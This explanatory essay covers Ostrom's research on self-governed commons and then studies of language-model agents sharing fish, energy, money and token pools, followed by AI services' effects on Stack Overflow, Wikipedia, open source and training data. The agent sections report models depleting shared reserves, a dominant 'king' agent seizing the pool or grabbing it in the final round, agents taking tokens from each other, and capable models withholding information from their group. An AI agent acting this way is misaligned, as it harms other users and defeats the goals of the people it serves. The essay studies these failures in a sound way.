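Real communities differ in too many ways to show which of the conditions matter most. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) used experiments to separate two of the possible causes, agreements and penalties. Some groups sharing a resource could talk, once or repeatedly, but could not punish anyone. Others could punish each other but not talk. A third set talked once and then had repeated chances to punish. The researchers concluded that groups can govern themselves without an outside enforcer.

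*Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource* (Mestelman, 2014) describes experiments in which letting participants talk made a large difference, although standard game theory predicts that it should make none if nobody can enforce a promise. Participants in some groups had 10 units of effort each, and those in other groups had 25, to divide between harvesting a shared resource and another use. Without talk, both kinds of group drifted towards the overuse that theory predicts. When participants could talk before every round, groups with 10 units each reached nearly 100 percent of the best possible net return, and groups with 25 units each reached about 60 percent.

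The gap may exist because someone with 25 units can take more by breaking a promise and do more harm before the others react. If so, better equipment could make an agreement harder to keep, even among people who trusted each other before.

Punishment without communication looks much less useful. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2016) found that letting participants punish each other did not increase cooperation or the yield from the resource, whereas communication did. Penalties may do little good if the group has never agreed on what they are for.

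### Survivors and failures

Ostrom also checked whether her conditions could tell lasting institutions from weaker ones. She scored 14 entries, some of which combine several places:

| Outcome | Number of entries | Conditions clearly met |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting | 6 | all that applied |
| Fragile | 3 | 3 to 5 |
| Failed | 5 | 0 to 3 |

The pattern is partly circular. Ostrom drew up the list from most of the lasting cases, so those were bound to score well, and she knew how the others had turned out when she scored them. Three groundwater basins under Los Angeles are a better test because she scored them twice. At first, users raced to pump water, and the basins met two of the eight conditions. Then the users negotiated limits, with help from courts and new water districts. After that, the basins met all eight, and the arrangements had lasted 30 to 40 years when Ostrom wrote. The basins were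 the same before and after, so geology cannot explain the difference.

Successful communities are easier to find than ones that vanished, which makes it hard to tell which rules helped them last. Suppose that 90 out of 100 villages had guards, and that half of all the villages failed for reasons unrelated to guarding. A researcher who visited the 50 survivors would find guards in about 45 of them and might wrongly credit the guards. Finding more successes would not solve the problem. Trawick, in *Scarcity, Equity, and Transparency*, identified the same set of rules in several successful irrigation systems in the Andes and Spain, but failed systems could have had those rules too. Ostrom acknowledged that her cases showed the feasibility of lasting self-government but "obviously not the likelihood" of it.

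Regional evidence makes it less likely that her cases were rare exceptions. Netting cites an estimate that communities owned 95 percent of the alpine pasture in Valais, and a review of research on Swiss alps found few reports of overuse. In Japan, thousands of villages managed about 12 million hectares of common land between 1600 and 1867. McKean had found none of these commons that suffered ecological destruction while it was still a commons. Old records may miss some damage, but success seems to have been normal in both places.

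A later comparison supports some of the conditions and casts doubt on one. In another contribution to *Tragedy revisited*, the historian Tine De Moor reports early results from the rulebooks of 30 historical commons in the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. Users met often, changed the rules as circumstances changed and had effective monitoring. But graduated penalties were very rare among commons that had lasted more than 200 years, and the longest-lived commons had the fewest rules with penalties. De Moor suggests that compulsory meetings helped people understand why the rules were necessary, so fewer broke them.

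This fits the experiments, in which talk did more than punishment. It is weaker evidence against graduated penalties than it first appears, though, because a rulebook lists the penalties that officials could impose. In Castellón, officials charged far less than the rules allowed and adjusted the amount to the offence, which the written rules would not show. Communities with more conflict may also have written more penalties in response. Peris-Albentosa (2015) argues in *Las huertas valencianas* that Ostrom's account of the Valencian case, and the earlier studies she relied on, need updating.

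### Size, outside rules and new technology

The largest of Ostrom's cases had about 15,000 users, and each lay within a single country. Most of the communities also had generations to adjust their rules by trial and error, often while demand changed slowly. The Japanese villages barely grew between 1721 and 1846, and Törbel could send people elsewhere. Newfoundland did not have generations to adjust, because the trawlers became much more powerful within a few decades.

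Ostrom accepted that Hardin's model can predict what happens when users can't communicate, trust each other or enforce agreements, and gave the Antarctic blue whale as an example. The whaling nations did communicate, though, in yearly negotiations. A more important difference from Valencia was that they could not check each other's catches. The Soviet inspectors worked for the ministry that ran the hunt, whereas a Valencian guard answered to the farmers.

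Outside governments can also damage working arrangements without meaning to. Fishers at Port Lameron, on Canada's Atlantic coast, had their own rules about who could fish where. Federal officials preferred one set of regulations for the whole coast, and at one point they froze the number of licences for herring nets without notice. Fishers who had been catching their own bait were suddenly breaking the law. People also took out licences they did not need, in case they could not get them later. In Newfoundland, the number of registered fishers more than doubled between 1974 and 1980, to 35,080, although one researcher estimated that only 11,197 people were actually fishing.

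Economic change can weaken a commons too. As wages rose in Switzerland, communal work became more expensive, and villages had to change their rules. Villages that required unanimous agreement adapted more slowly. Although people accept a rule more readily when they have a say in it, letting any one of them veto changes can keep a bad rule in place.

New technology can remove the need that held a community together. Ruth Meinzen-Dick, also in *Tragedy revisited*, reports that when many farmers in India get wells and no longer rely on canals for all their water, they stop contributing to the organisations that run the canals. Neighbours without wells still need the canals but have fewer people to share the work. The farmers' withdrawal is close to a direct test of the first of the five conditions, lasting need.

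The wells also draw on a shared resource, groundwater, which is harder to manage because nobody can see how much is left or exactly where an aquifer ends. Meinzen-Dick and colleagues have tried to make it visible with a game in which villagers choose crops and see how the simulated water level changes. Indian communities that played it were significantly more likely to adopt groundwater rules than similar communities that did not.

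## Language models sharing an energy reserve

Researchers can test whether a shared resource survives without a particular rule by using language-model agents, AI systems that use a large language model to take actions over many steps. Nobody can rerun the history of Törbel without its cattle rule. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents share a resource such as a lake whose fish double every month up to a limit. Most models exhausted the resource within two months, and the best, GPT-4o, sustained it for a full year in 53 percent of runs.

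Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, built a test closer to the dependence argument. They told each agent to look after its own supply and then calculated whether agents with that goal should have preserved the resource.

### Four copies of one model

In each run, four copies of the same model act as households that both produce and use electricity. Each household has a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needs 10 kWh at night. Even if it stores the whole surplus in its own battery, it is 2.75 kWh short, and it can request the missing amount from a reserve that all four share. It can also give some of its surplus to the reserve, or switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. If the reserve runs out, the public grid supplies the rest at a high price.

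The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full. It refills by the same logistic rule as the fish stock in the earlier example, so it refills fastest when half full. Heavy use also slowly lowers its capacity.

Each agent's goal, set in its prompt, was to keep its own electricity service going for as long as the run lasted. The prompt included a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily would lower its future capacity "for everyone, including you", but no instruction to preserve it or cooperate. The agents could not communicate, and each round they saw how full the reserve was and how much it would refill, but not what the others had taken or when the run would end.

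Each model had ten 24-round runs in each condition. Together the four households needed 11 kWh a round from the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed only the refill rate, so that this demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the most the reserve could regain in a round. They measured the shortfall as how far the reserve was below half its capacity at the end of each round, as a fraction of that half, averaged over the run. A reserve that was empty for half the run and at least half full for the rest would have a shortfall of 0.5.

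| Demand relative to peak refill | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak refill per round (kWh) | 13.75 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 9.17 |
| Shortfall, GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Shortfall, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Shortfall, Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Shortfall if no agent ever holds back | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

All three models maintained the reserve when the refill could cover demand and depleted it when the refill could not. At the highest demand, the reserve became nearly empty in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20. The households paid for this themselves, because they bought more than 93 percent of the expensive grid electricity in the second half of the run.

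The last row of the table is calculated from the study's published equations for four hypothetical agents that store all their surplus, request everything they still lack and switch nothing off while the reserve lasts. Grok's results are almost identical to theirs. GPT and Gemini held back somewhat, but not enough.

The same row shows why the good results at 0.8 and 1.0 are not evidence that the models were conserving the reserve. An agent could not request more than it lacked, and in those conditions the refill covered everything that the households lacked, so agents that ignored the reserve would have scored just as well.

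### Whether the agents could have avoided it

Depletion is avoidable if the agents could have followed a plan that would have sustained the resource. To test this, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks under the same rules. They assigned a cost of 1 to each kWh bought from the grid and 0.5 to each kWh switched off, and discounted later costs. In the first benchmark, a planner chooses one policy for all four households to minimise their total cost. In the second, each household minimises only its own cost, given what the others do. With a discount factor of 0.95, the reserve never falls below half in either benchmark.

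Households need to give up little to preserve the reserve. At the highest demand, they want 1.83 kWh a round more than the reserve can regain. Apart from a small allowance for wear, the reserve would hold if each household switched off 0.46 kWh, less than 5 percent of its night-time demand, at a cost of 0.23 a round. If nobody holds back, the reserve fails around round 14, and every household then lacks 2.75 kWh a night. The cheapest option left is to switch off that much, which costs each household 1.38 a round, six times the cost of preserving the reserve.

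A selfish household might leave conservation to the other three. It would gain 0.23 a round until the reserve failed after about 34 rounds. With a discount factor of 0.90, those gains are worth 2.2 today and the later losses only 0.3, so the household has good reason to do it. In this simplified calculation, the gains and losses balance at a discount factor of about 0.95. In the study's fuller calculation, self-interested households preserve the reserve completely at 0.94 and above.

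Self-interested households with a discount factor of 0.90 produce shortfalls of 0.356 and 0.582 in the two scarce conditions. The models' results match those of self-interested households with discount factors between about 0.90 and 0.92, so Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the models to "impatient optimisers". They add that the match does not measure a discount factor inside the models, and that limited planning or a poor understanding of how the reserve refills could produce the same pattern.

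That caution matters because the imaginary agents that never hold back also have shortfalls of 0.356 and 0.582. A household that carefully weighs the future at 0.90 drains the reserve as fast as one that never considers the future, so we cannot distinguish the two by their shortfalls.

The agents eventually cut back. In Grok's runs, about ten rounds remained after the reserve ran out, and the four households were short roughly 107 kWh in total over those rounds. They bought only about 28 kWh from the grid, so they must have covered most of the rest by reducing their use. The reduction was about 2 kWh per household each night, more than four times what would have preserved the reserve if they had started in the first round.

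### More reasoning and faster refill

Giving the models more time to reason helped only Gemini. At the highest demand, its shortfall fell from 0.455 to 0.102, while GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463, which could be chance, and Grok's barely changed. Even with more reasoning, Gemini's average reserve fell below half before the end.

The researchers also tried a reserve that refilled about one and a half times as fast, and raised demand to keep it at 1.2 times the peak refill. The shortfalls rose to 0.630 for GPT and Gemini and 0.717 for Grok. Demand now exceeded the peak refill by 2.7 kWh a round instead of 1.83, and the reserve was no bigger, so it ran out sooner.

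The results in this condition are evidence against comparing the models to impatient optimisers. Self-interested households with a discount factor of 0.90 would have had a shortfall of only 0.193, far less than any of the models. Agents that never hold back would have had a shortfall of about 0.71, again very close to Grok's. At least for Grok, "takes whatever it lacks" describes the behaviour better than any single discount factor.

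### How far the experiment tests dependence

The households depended only slightly on the reserve. In the main conditions, each needed 10 kWh at night, but only 7 kWh of that was fixed demand, which its own surplus of 7.25 kWh could cover. An empty reserve would therefore affect only flexible uses, and the grid was a backup. Agents that would shut down without the reserve might have taken more care of it, but the experiment can't show whether they would.

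Two of the three models were also smaller, cheaper versions of larger models. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds beyond what they could infer from the reserve and their own batteries. An agent in round 10 could see that the reserve was low, but not that it had been falling for several rounds or that a neighbour was taking more than its share.

The agents also had no way to agree on limits, monitor each other or punish anyone, so the design left out most of the features Ostrom found in lasting commons. Communication alone might have helped, since Piatti and colleagues found that it reduced overuse by 21 percent in GovSim.

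Four identical agents might not need to talk in order to cooperate, because each could expect the others to reason as it does. But the prompt did not mention that they were copies, and knowing this may not be enough. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that models struggled to cooperate with more than one other player, even when told how similar those players were to them.

The way an agent reasons may matter more. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, compared two reasoning methods in GovSim runs where agents couldn't communicate. In the first, each agent predicted what the others would do and chose its best response. In the second, each agent worked out from the shared situation how the group should divide the task, then did its own part. The second method raised the total harvest from 207 to 400 with the same models. Some of the failures in groups that can't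 communicate may therefore be fairly easy to fix.

### Hundreds of agents and users who copy success

Much larger groups of assistants working for different people may share a resource. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write short computer programs as strategies for such groups. They told the models to be either selfish or collective, using words such as "prosocial" for the latter. They collected 512 programs for each model and attitude in each of three games.

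In each round of the commons game, a player takes either a restrained share of the stock or twice as much. Regrowth replaces the harvest if everyone is restrained, but the stock is gone after one round if everyone takes double. In one of the other two games, players pay into a public fund that benefits everyone, and in the other, they have to contribute enough as a group to avert a disaster.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that ran one of these programs. After playing in groups of 4 or 64, each user compared results with another user chosen at random and sometimes copied that user's choice of model and attitude. The chance of copying was:

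chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is how much better the other user did, on a scale that runs up to 1. Users copied an equally successful user half the time, and the most successful possible user 73 percent of the time if they themselves had done as badly as possible. The table shows the average results at the end of 2,000 rounds of copying, with welfare on a scale from 0 (the worst possible total) to 100 (the best).

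| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91 | 15 |
| Public fund | 40% | 11% | 65 | 4 |
| Averting a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57 | 23 |

As with Hardin's herders, a player in a larger group bears less of the damage from taking more. A player who takes double removes an extra 1/8 of the stock in a group of four, but an extra 1/128 in a group of 64.

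Restraint is also more likely to spread when groups are small. If half of all users are collective, a group of four has a one in sixteen chance of consisting entirely of collective users, who do well and attract imitators. For a group of 64, the chance is about one in 18 billion billion.

Collective instructions were not always enough either. In the commons game, groups of 64 of Gemini's collective programs achieved only half of the possible welfare.

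The simulation leaves out much that could protect a real commons, such as users who care about more than their results and programs that can communicate or recognise individual players. The outcome also depends on how strongly users favour success when they copy, although larger groups were still riskier at the other strengths Willis and colleagues tried. The results are a reason to expect pressure towards selfish assistants, but they do not show how strong that pressure would be in practice.

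### One agent with more power

Giving one agent more power could protect a resource, because that agent controls more of the total load and gains more by conserving. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested eleven models in a game where four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for twelve rounds. Whatever they leave doubles each round, up to $120. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what all four leave. In the "king" version, three agents choose first and may take up to $30 each. The king then sees what is left and may take all of it.

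A king who takes everything left in the reserve earns much less over the whole game. Suppose the other three take $15 each and leave $75. If the king also takes $15, he earns 5 + 15 = $20 and can do the same every round, for a total of $240. If he takes all $75, he earns $25 once and nothing afterwards.

Many kings overused the pool anyway. GPT-5 kept it going for all twelve rounds in every run among equals. None of its five runs with a king lasted that long, and they averaged 3.8 rounds. With GPT-4o-mini, the king took an average of 96 percent of what was left, and the pool collapsed after one round. Across the eleven models, a king cut the share of runs that survived by 73 percent. A "boss" who also chose last but could take no more than $30 cut that share by 35 percent, so limiting how much the strongest agent could take prevented much of the damage.

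In separate tests, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions, and at least 92 percent of the time the six models that Borah tested correctly answered that conserving would yield more over several rounds. The king could work out how to protect the pool and usually had enough power to do so, but the model seems not to have applied in the game what it could work out when asked.

The pool survived under a king in all five of GPT-4o's runs and two of o3's. In the runs that Borah plots for these two models, the king took little until the final round and then took a large share. The agents knew how many rounds remained, so these kings protected the pool only for as long as they needed it. The energy study prevented this by hiding from its agents when the run would end.

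### Agents that write their own rules

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents make binding rules for a version of GovSim's fishery. Each agent needs seven fish a round, and an agent drops out permanently if it runs out of savings and cannot catch enough. The agents propose laws as short programs. Software tests each proposal and shows the voters a preview, and the law takes effect if a majority votes for it. A law can limit catches, impose fines, redistribute savings or expel a member.

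Rehm ran eight models five times each on three lakes. In total, the agents need 35 fish a round:

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Runs that survived without starvation, no laws | Runs that survived without starvation, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | falls from 50 to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small for five | falls from 50 to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws seem to have helped on the abundant lake, although the difference could be chance, given that Rehm made six comparisons. More surprisingly, nearly half of the runs without laws failed there, even though the lake could supply far more fish than the agents needed. Unlike the households in the energy study, these agents could take more than they needed. This is another reason to doubt that the households were showing restraint when energy was plentiful.

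The smallest lake can feed exactly four agents, so the group has to lose a member or find another source of food. Törbel faced a similar problem and relied partly on emigration. Among Rehm's agents, laws whose preview named the members to be expelled made up 17 percent of proposals, but only 1.6 percent of those laws passed. In a separate test, Rehm showed voters different versions of one law. They approved it 8 percent of the time when the preview named someone who would have to leave at once, and 55 percent of the time when the removal would come later and the preview named nobody.

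Two changes each raised survival on the smallest lake from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. One was more time to reason, which worked because the agents passed more laws removing members. The other was a treasury with 100 units of savings, which let the group survive with all five agents in nearly every successful run.

Leaders can help too, if their power is limited. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents in a similar game elected a leader who proposed a plan, but each agent still chose its own catch. Elected leadership raised survival time by 129 percent and a measure of group welfare by 55 percent. These leaders could only persuade, and the group could replace them in the next election, whereas Borah's kings could take the whole pool. The two studies used different models and rules, so the comparison is only suggestive.

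### Stronger models

The larger models did best in GovSim, but later results suggest that these failures may not disappear as models improve. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a task in which models could help others without losing anything and were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. The more capable o3 reached 17 percent of the best possible result, while o3-mini reached 50 percent. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it.

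A model can also cooperate without adjusting to the situation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a game in which players pay into a shared fund and may lose their savings if it misses a target. Most models paid roughly a fair share at every level of risk, including zero. When asked separately, several correctly identified the better choice at each level, but they kept paying the same amount. Habitually taking or giving a fair share protects a resource only if the shares add up to an amount the resource can sustain.

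In *The agents, they just want to talk*, the blogger snats describes an informal test of a more recent model. Snats gave five GPT-5.6 agents limited budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces, and told them to live as long as possible. The agents could also draw on a common pool, and the first to notice it raced to claim it. In one session, the agents discovered that they could take tokens from each other, and one took 1,750 from another.

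These were a few sessions run by a hobbyist, and unlike a fish stock, the pool gained a fixed 1,000 tokens at set times, however little the agents had left in it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a similar example from business, a team of agents whose shared credits for an online service reset every day. Agents that empty such a pool leave the others short until the next refill but do not reduce that refill, so it can make sense for a selfish agent to take as much as possible. In the energy study, taking less would have left the agents themselves better off.

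## AI services and the websites they learn from

AI companies also share a resource: the writing, code and answers that people publish on the web. Their models learn from this material, and many AI services also look up current pages when answering questions. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* that some of the last large models whose makers disclosed their training data learned partly from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The network's largest site is Stack Overflow, where programmers help each other for free.

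Any number of models can learn from the same text because copying doesn't use it up, but the supply of new text can still shrink. People write for these sites because they came to ask something, because others read and thank them, or because visitors bring in advertising money. An AI service that answers people's questions itself can remove all of these reasons. Existing text also goes out of date. If a tenth of the correct programming answers became outdated each year and nobody added new ones, fewer than half would still be correct after seven years.

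The agents in this case are the companies that run AI services, not their models. These companies can harm the websites their models learn from by drawing away visitors and overloading servers with automated requests. Text from their models can also get into the data that later models learn from.

### Stack Overflow

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow has fallen by more than 99 percent since 2014. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) takes these counts from the site's public database:

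| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The recent counts are approximate. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) used the same database in early August, more than two months earlier, and gives 3,314 for December 2025. The database omits deleted questions, and moderators have had more time to delete older ones, so the true fall is probably slightly steeper.

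Stack Overflow was losing questions before ChatGPT existed. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, a slow decline began around June 2020, after years of complaints that moderators closed newcomers' questions too readily. PPC Land cites research in which 49 percent of 968 posts by new users ran into an obstacle, such as being closed or getting no response.

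By a rough calculation, the old decline could explain only part of the drop in questions by 2025. Questions fell from 1,855,259 in 2020 to 1,336,266 in 2022, or about 15 percent a year. At that rate, the site would have received about 820,000 questions in 2025, but it received 108,981.

The calculation assumes that the old decline would not have sped up by itself. del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, avoided this assumption by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and two covered mathematics, at which the free version was then poor. They fitted this equation to the weekly number of posts, counting both questions and answers:

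log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release, otherwise 0)

The site effect accounts for Stack Overflow's greater size, and the week effect accounts for anything that affected all the sites alike, such as a holiday. β is the extra fall on Stack Overflow, which averaged 15 percent over six months and had reached 25 percent by the end. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider this a minimum, because some people on the comparison sites used ChatGPT too.

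The data end in May 2023, before most of the fall. Repeating the comparison today would be hard because newer models are good at mathematics and programmers in China have capable models of their own. But no other proposed explanation comes close to accounting for such a large and rapid fall.

### Which questions disappeared

Han and colleagues used a language model to sort 54,600 questions, mostly about the programming language Python, by difficulty. Basic questions fell from an average of 33 percent before ChatGPT to about 7 percent three years after its release, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent. To check whether this was an older trend, the team repeated the topic-mix part of the analysis for 2019 to 2022 and found no similar shift. That check cannot rule out another cause that coincided with ChatGPT's release.

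They conclude that easy knowledge is eroding first while harder knowledge persists. The second half of that conclusion is true only of shares. Applying their percentages to the site's totals, which is rough because most of the site is not about Python, gives a different picture:

| | November 2022 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All new questions | 109,120 | 4,166 |
| Advanced share | 15% | 54% |
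| Advanced questions | about 16,000 | about 2,200 |

The number of advanced questions fell by more than 80 percent. People stopped asking hard questions too, only somewhat more slowly.

The site also needs experts to answer the remaining questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that newcomers and experts cut back by similar amounts in the first six months. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). If experts leave because there is little worth answering, people with hard questions have less reason to post them.

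Stack Overflow's management rejects talk of the site's death. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company acknowledges that 64 percent of developers in its survey visit less often for simple questions. The company says that developers also report asking more advanced questions and coming to check answers from AI. The claim about advanced questions is hard to reconcile with the counts. The claim about checking AI answers may well be true, since the database does not record reading, and the site still holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers.

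### Wikipedia and other publishers

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, which are model-written summaries, above its search results in the United States. It did not show them by default in the European Union until 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this delay to separate the effect of the summaries from other changes. They compared search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and, separately, in French.

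| Average search visits per article per month | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

English visits fell to 84.3 percent of their earlier level and German visits to 89.2 percent. Dividing the first by the second gives 94.5 percent, so the summaries reduced English Wikipedia's search visits by about 5.5 percent. The same comparison with French visits gives a reduction of 4.8 percent. Someone who looked only at the English articles would have attributed the full 15.7 percent drop to Google, a loss about three times as large.

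The estimate depends on the assumption that English, German and French readers would otherwise have changed their habits in the same way. It is also an average that includes many people who never saw a summary, since only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss came from American readers, they made 12 to 14 percent fewer visits from search. Google disputes the study's measure of referrals, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

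Later figures suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. The Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views on Wikipedia, which it runs, were about 8 percent lower in 2025 than in the same months of 2024. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* explains that the foundation had first found bots disguised as people and reclassified traffic from March to August. If the 2024 figures still include such bots, part of the fall comes from better filtering. The foundation blames both AI and social platforms, and a year-on-year comparison cannot separate their effects.

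A drop in visits harms Wikipedia only if it leads to less writing or less money. The Wikimedia Foundation warned in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors. Evidence of less writing is limited so far. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2025) compared articles that resembled ChatGPT's own answers on the same subjects with articles that did not. Among new and popular articles, those that resembled ChatGPT's answers lost more views and more edits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe the evidence on edits as weaker than the evidence on views.

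Publishers that depend on advertising lose income with each lost visit. PPC Land reports a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users in which AI Overviews cut clicks to ordinary results by 39.8 percent when they appeared. The overviews did not make users more satisfied with their searches. The gap between this figure and Wikipedia's 5 percent is smaller than it looks, because the 39.8 percent covers only searches that showed a summary, while the 5 percent covers all search visits. If a summary appeared on one search in eight and removed 40 percent of the clicks, total clicks would fall by 5 percent.

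Some sites have already closed. The German publisher Bauer gave lost clicks as one of three reasons for shutting a digital subsidiary with 160 jobs, and Overfishing.org, a non-commercial reference site, shut down after 21 years. Google replies that the summaries send people to helpful pages and that the remaining clicks are higher quality. Reddit, the discussion site, may be an example. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which its communities gained comments and commenters after the summaries arrived, perhaps because the summaries link to Reddit so often.

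### Open-source projects without readers

Much of the world's software depends on open-source projects, whose code anyone may use for free. Their maintainers often earn money or a reputation from people who read their manuals, report faults and hire them. AI coding tools can choose and install a project without the user visiting its site or learning its name.

Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, built an economic model of the consequences. A developer pays to write a program before knowing how good it will be, then decides whether to share it. Sharing costs money too, for documentation and upkeep, and it pays off only if:

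users × share who deal with the project directly × reward per direct user > cost of sharing

Suppose a project has 10,000 users and 80 percent of them visit its site. Each visitor brings in $3 a year, and sharing the project costs the maintainer $15,000. The maintainer takes in $24,000 and carries on. An AI tool then doubles the number of users but cuts the share who visit to 20 percent. Income drops to $12,000, which no longer covers the cost, so the maintainer gives up the project even though more people use it.

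AI also makes software easier to write, which encourages new projects. In the model, this benefit outweighs the loss of income if only professional developers use AI and ordinary users still deal with projects directly. Once ordinary users also rely on AI, the loss is larger, so fewer developers share their work, its average quality falls, and users can end up worse off despite better tools.

Koren and colleagues support this theoretical result mainly with one example, Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages. Its downloads kept rising, but its creator reported that visits to the manual had fallen about 40 percent since early 2023 and that revenue had fallen close to 80 percent. The rising downloads make it unlikely that people lost interest in Tailwind. But the company earns its money from ready-made page designs, which AI tools can also produce, so fewer visits to the manual may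 not be the main reason for the lost revenue.

*Coding Alone?* offers broader evidence from GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. Developers' output became less closely tied to how much they took part in public reviews and comments. Their contact with other projects and new people fell less. The study compares individual developers with their own earlier behaviour, so a change in who uses the site cannot explain these results. It measures participation and does not show whether developers now share what they know in other ways.

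### The cost of crawlers

Developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that request one page after another. People mostly want the same popular pages, so a large site keeps copies of these in caches, servers that can answer quickly using few resources. Crawlers request every page, and their requests for obscure ones often have to go to the main data centre because the caches have no copy.

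The Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* reports that bots account for 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of the most expensive traffic. By that ratio, a bot's page view generates about three and a half times as much expensive traffic as a person's, although the two percentages may not count exactly the same requests. Pew Research Center reports more than 88 billion views by bots in 2025. Not all of these bots belong to AI companies.

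Small sites have fewer machines and staff to handle crawler traffic. Willis and colleagues mention that crawlers competing for training data have knocked some small code-hosting sites offline. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, reported in *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024) that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in a month, costing it more than $5,000 in bandwidth. Drew DeVault, who founded the code-hosting site SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that he spent between 20 and 100 percent of his time in any given week fending off crawlers.

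Much of this load is unnecessary, because Wikimedia and Stack Exchange both publish their text as bulk downloads that anyone can use, and a crawler that waits between requests rarely causes problems. Under open access, though, a developer who slows down collects less data, while the site still receives heavy traffic from other developers' crawlers.

Server capacity comes back as soon as the requests stop, much as the shared credits in the previous section reset every day. The lasting harm comes from how site owners respond. Some demand a login, block whole regions or make each visitor's computer solve a puzzle before loading the page. These measures also turn away readers, researchers and archives. A volunteer who quits after months of outages may not come back.

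### Training on model output

As more of the web comes from models, new models increasingly learn from the output of old ones. Rare facts are the first to suffer. Take 100 texts, one of which describes an unusual side effect of a drug. A model learns the frequencies exactly and writes 100 new texts at random. The chance that none of them mentions the side effect is:

0.99^100 = 37 percent

If the next model learns only from the new texts, a fact missing from them cannot return. The chance of losing the side effect rises to 53 percent after two generations and to more than 80 percent after ten. A fact that appeared in ten of the original texts has almost no chance of vanishing in the first generation. The models therefore drift towards what is already common, even though none of them makes a mistake.

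Shumailov and colleagues made this problem famous in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. The later models produced more and more repetitive text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When every round included a tenth of the original data, the models became only slightly worse.

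Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, examined what happens when developers add each generation's output to the earlier data instead of replacing it. For a simple statistical model they could calculate the answer exactly. If e is the error of the first model, then after n generations:

error when new data replace old = n × e

error when data accumulate ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × e

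After ten generations, the first error is 10e and the second is at most 1.55e. The second error never exceeds 1.65e, however many generations follow. Experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same contrast.

If the developer in the drug example keeps the original 100 texts, at least one text always mentions the side effect. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared training on model output to making a photocopy of a photocopy, but a developer who still has the original can copy that instead. Real developers keep their old data and filter the new, so the collapse in the 2024 experiment is unlikely to happen to them by accident.

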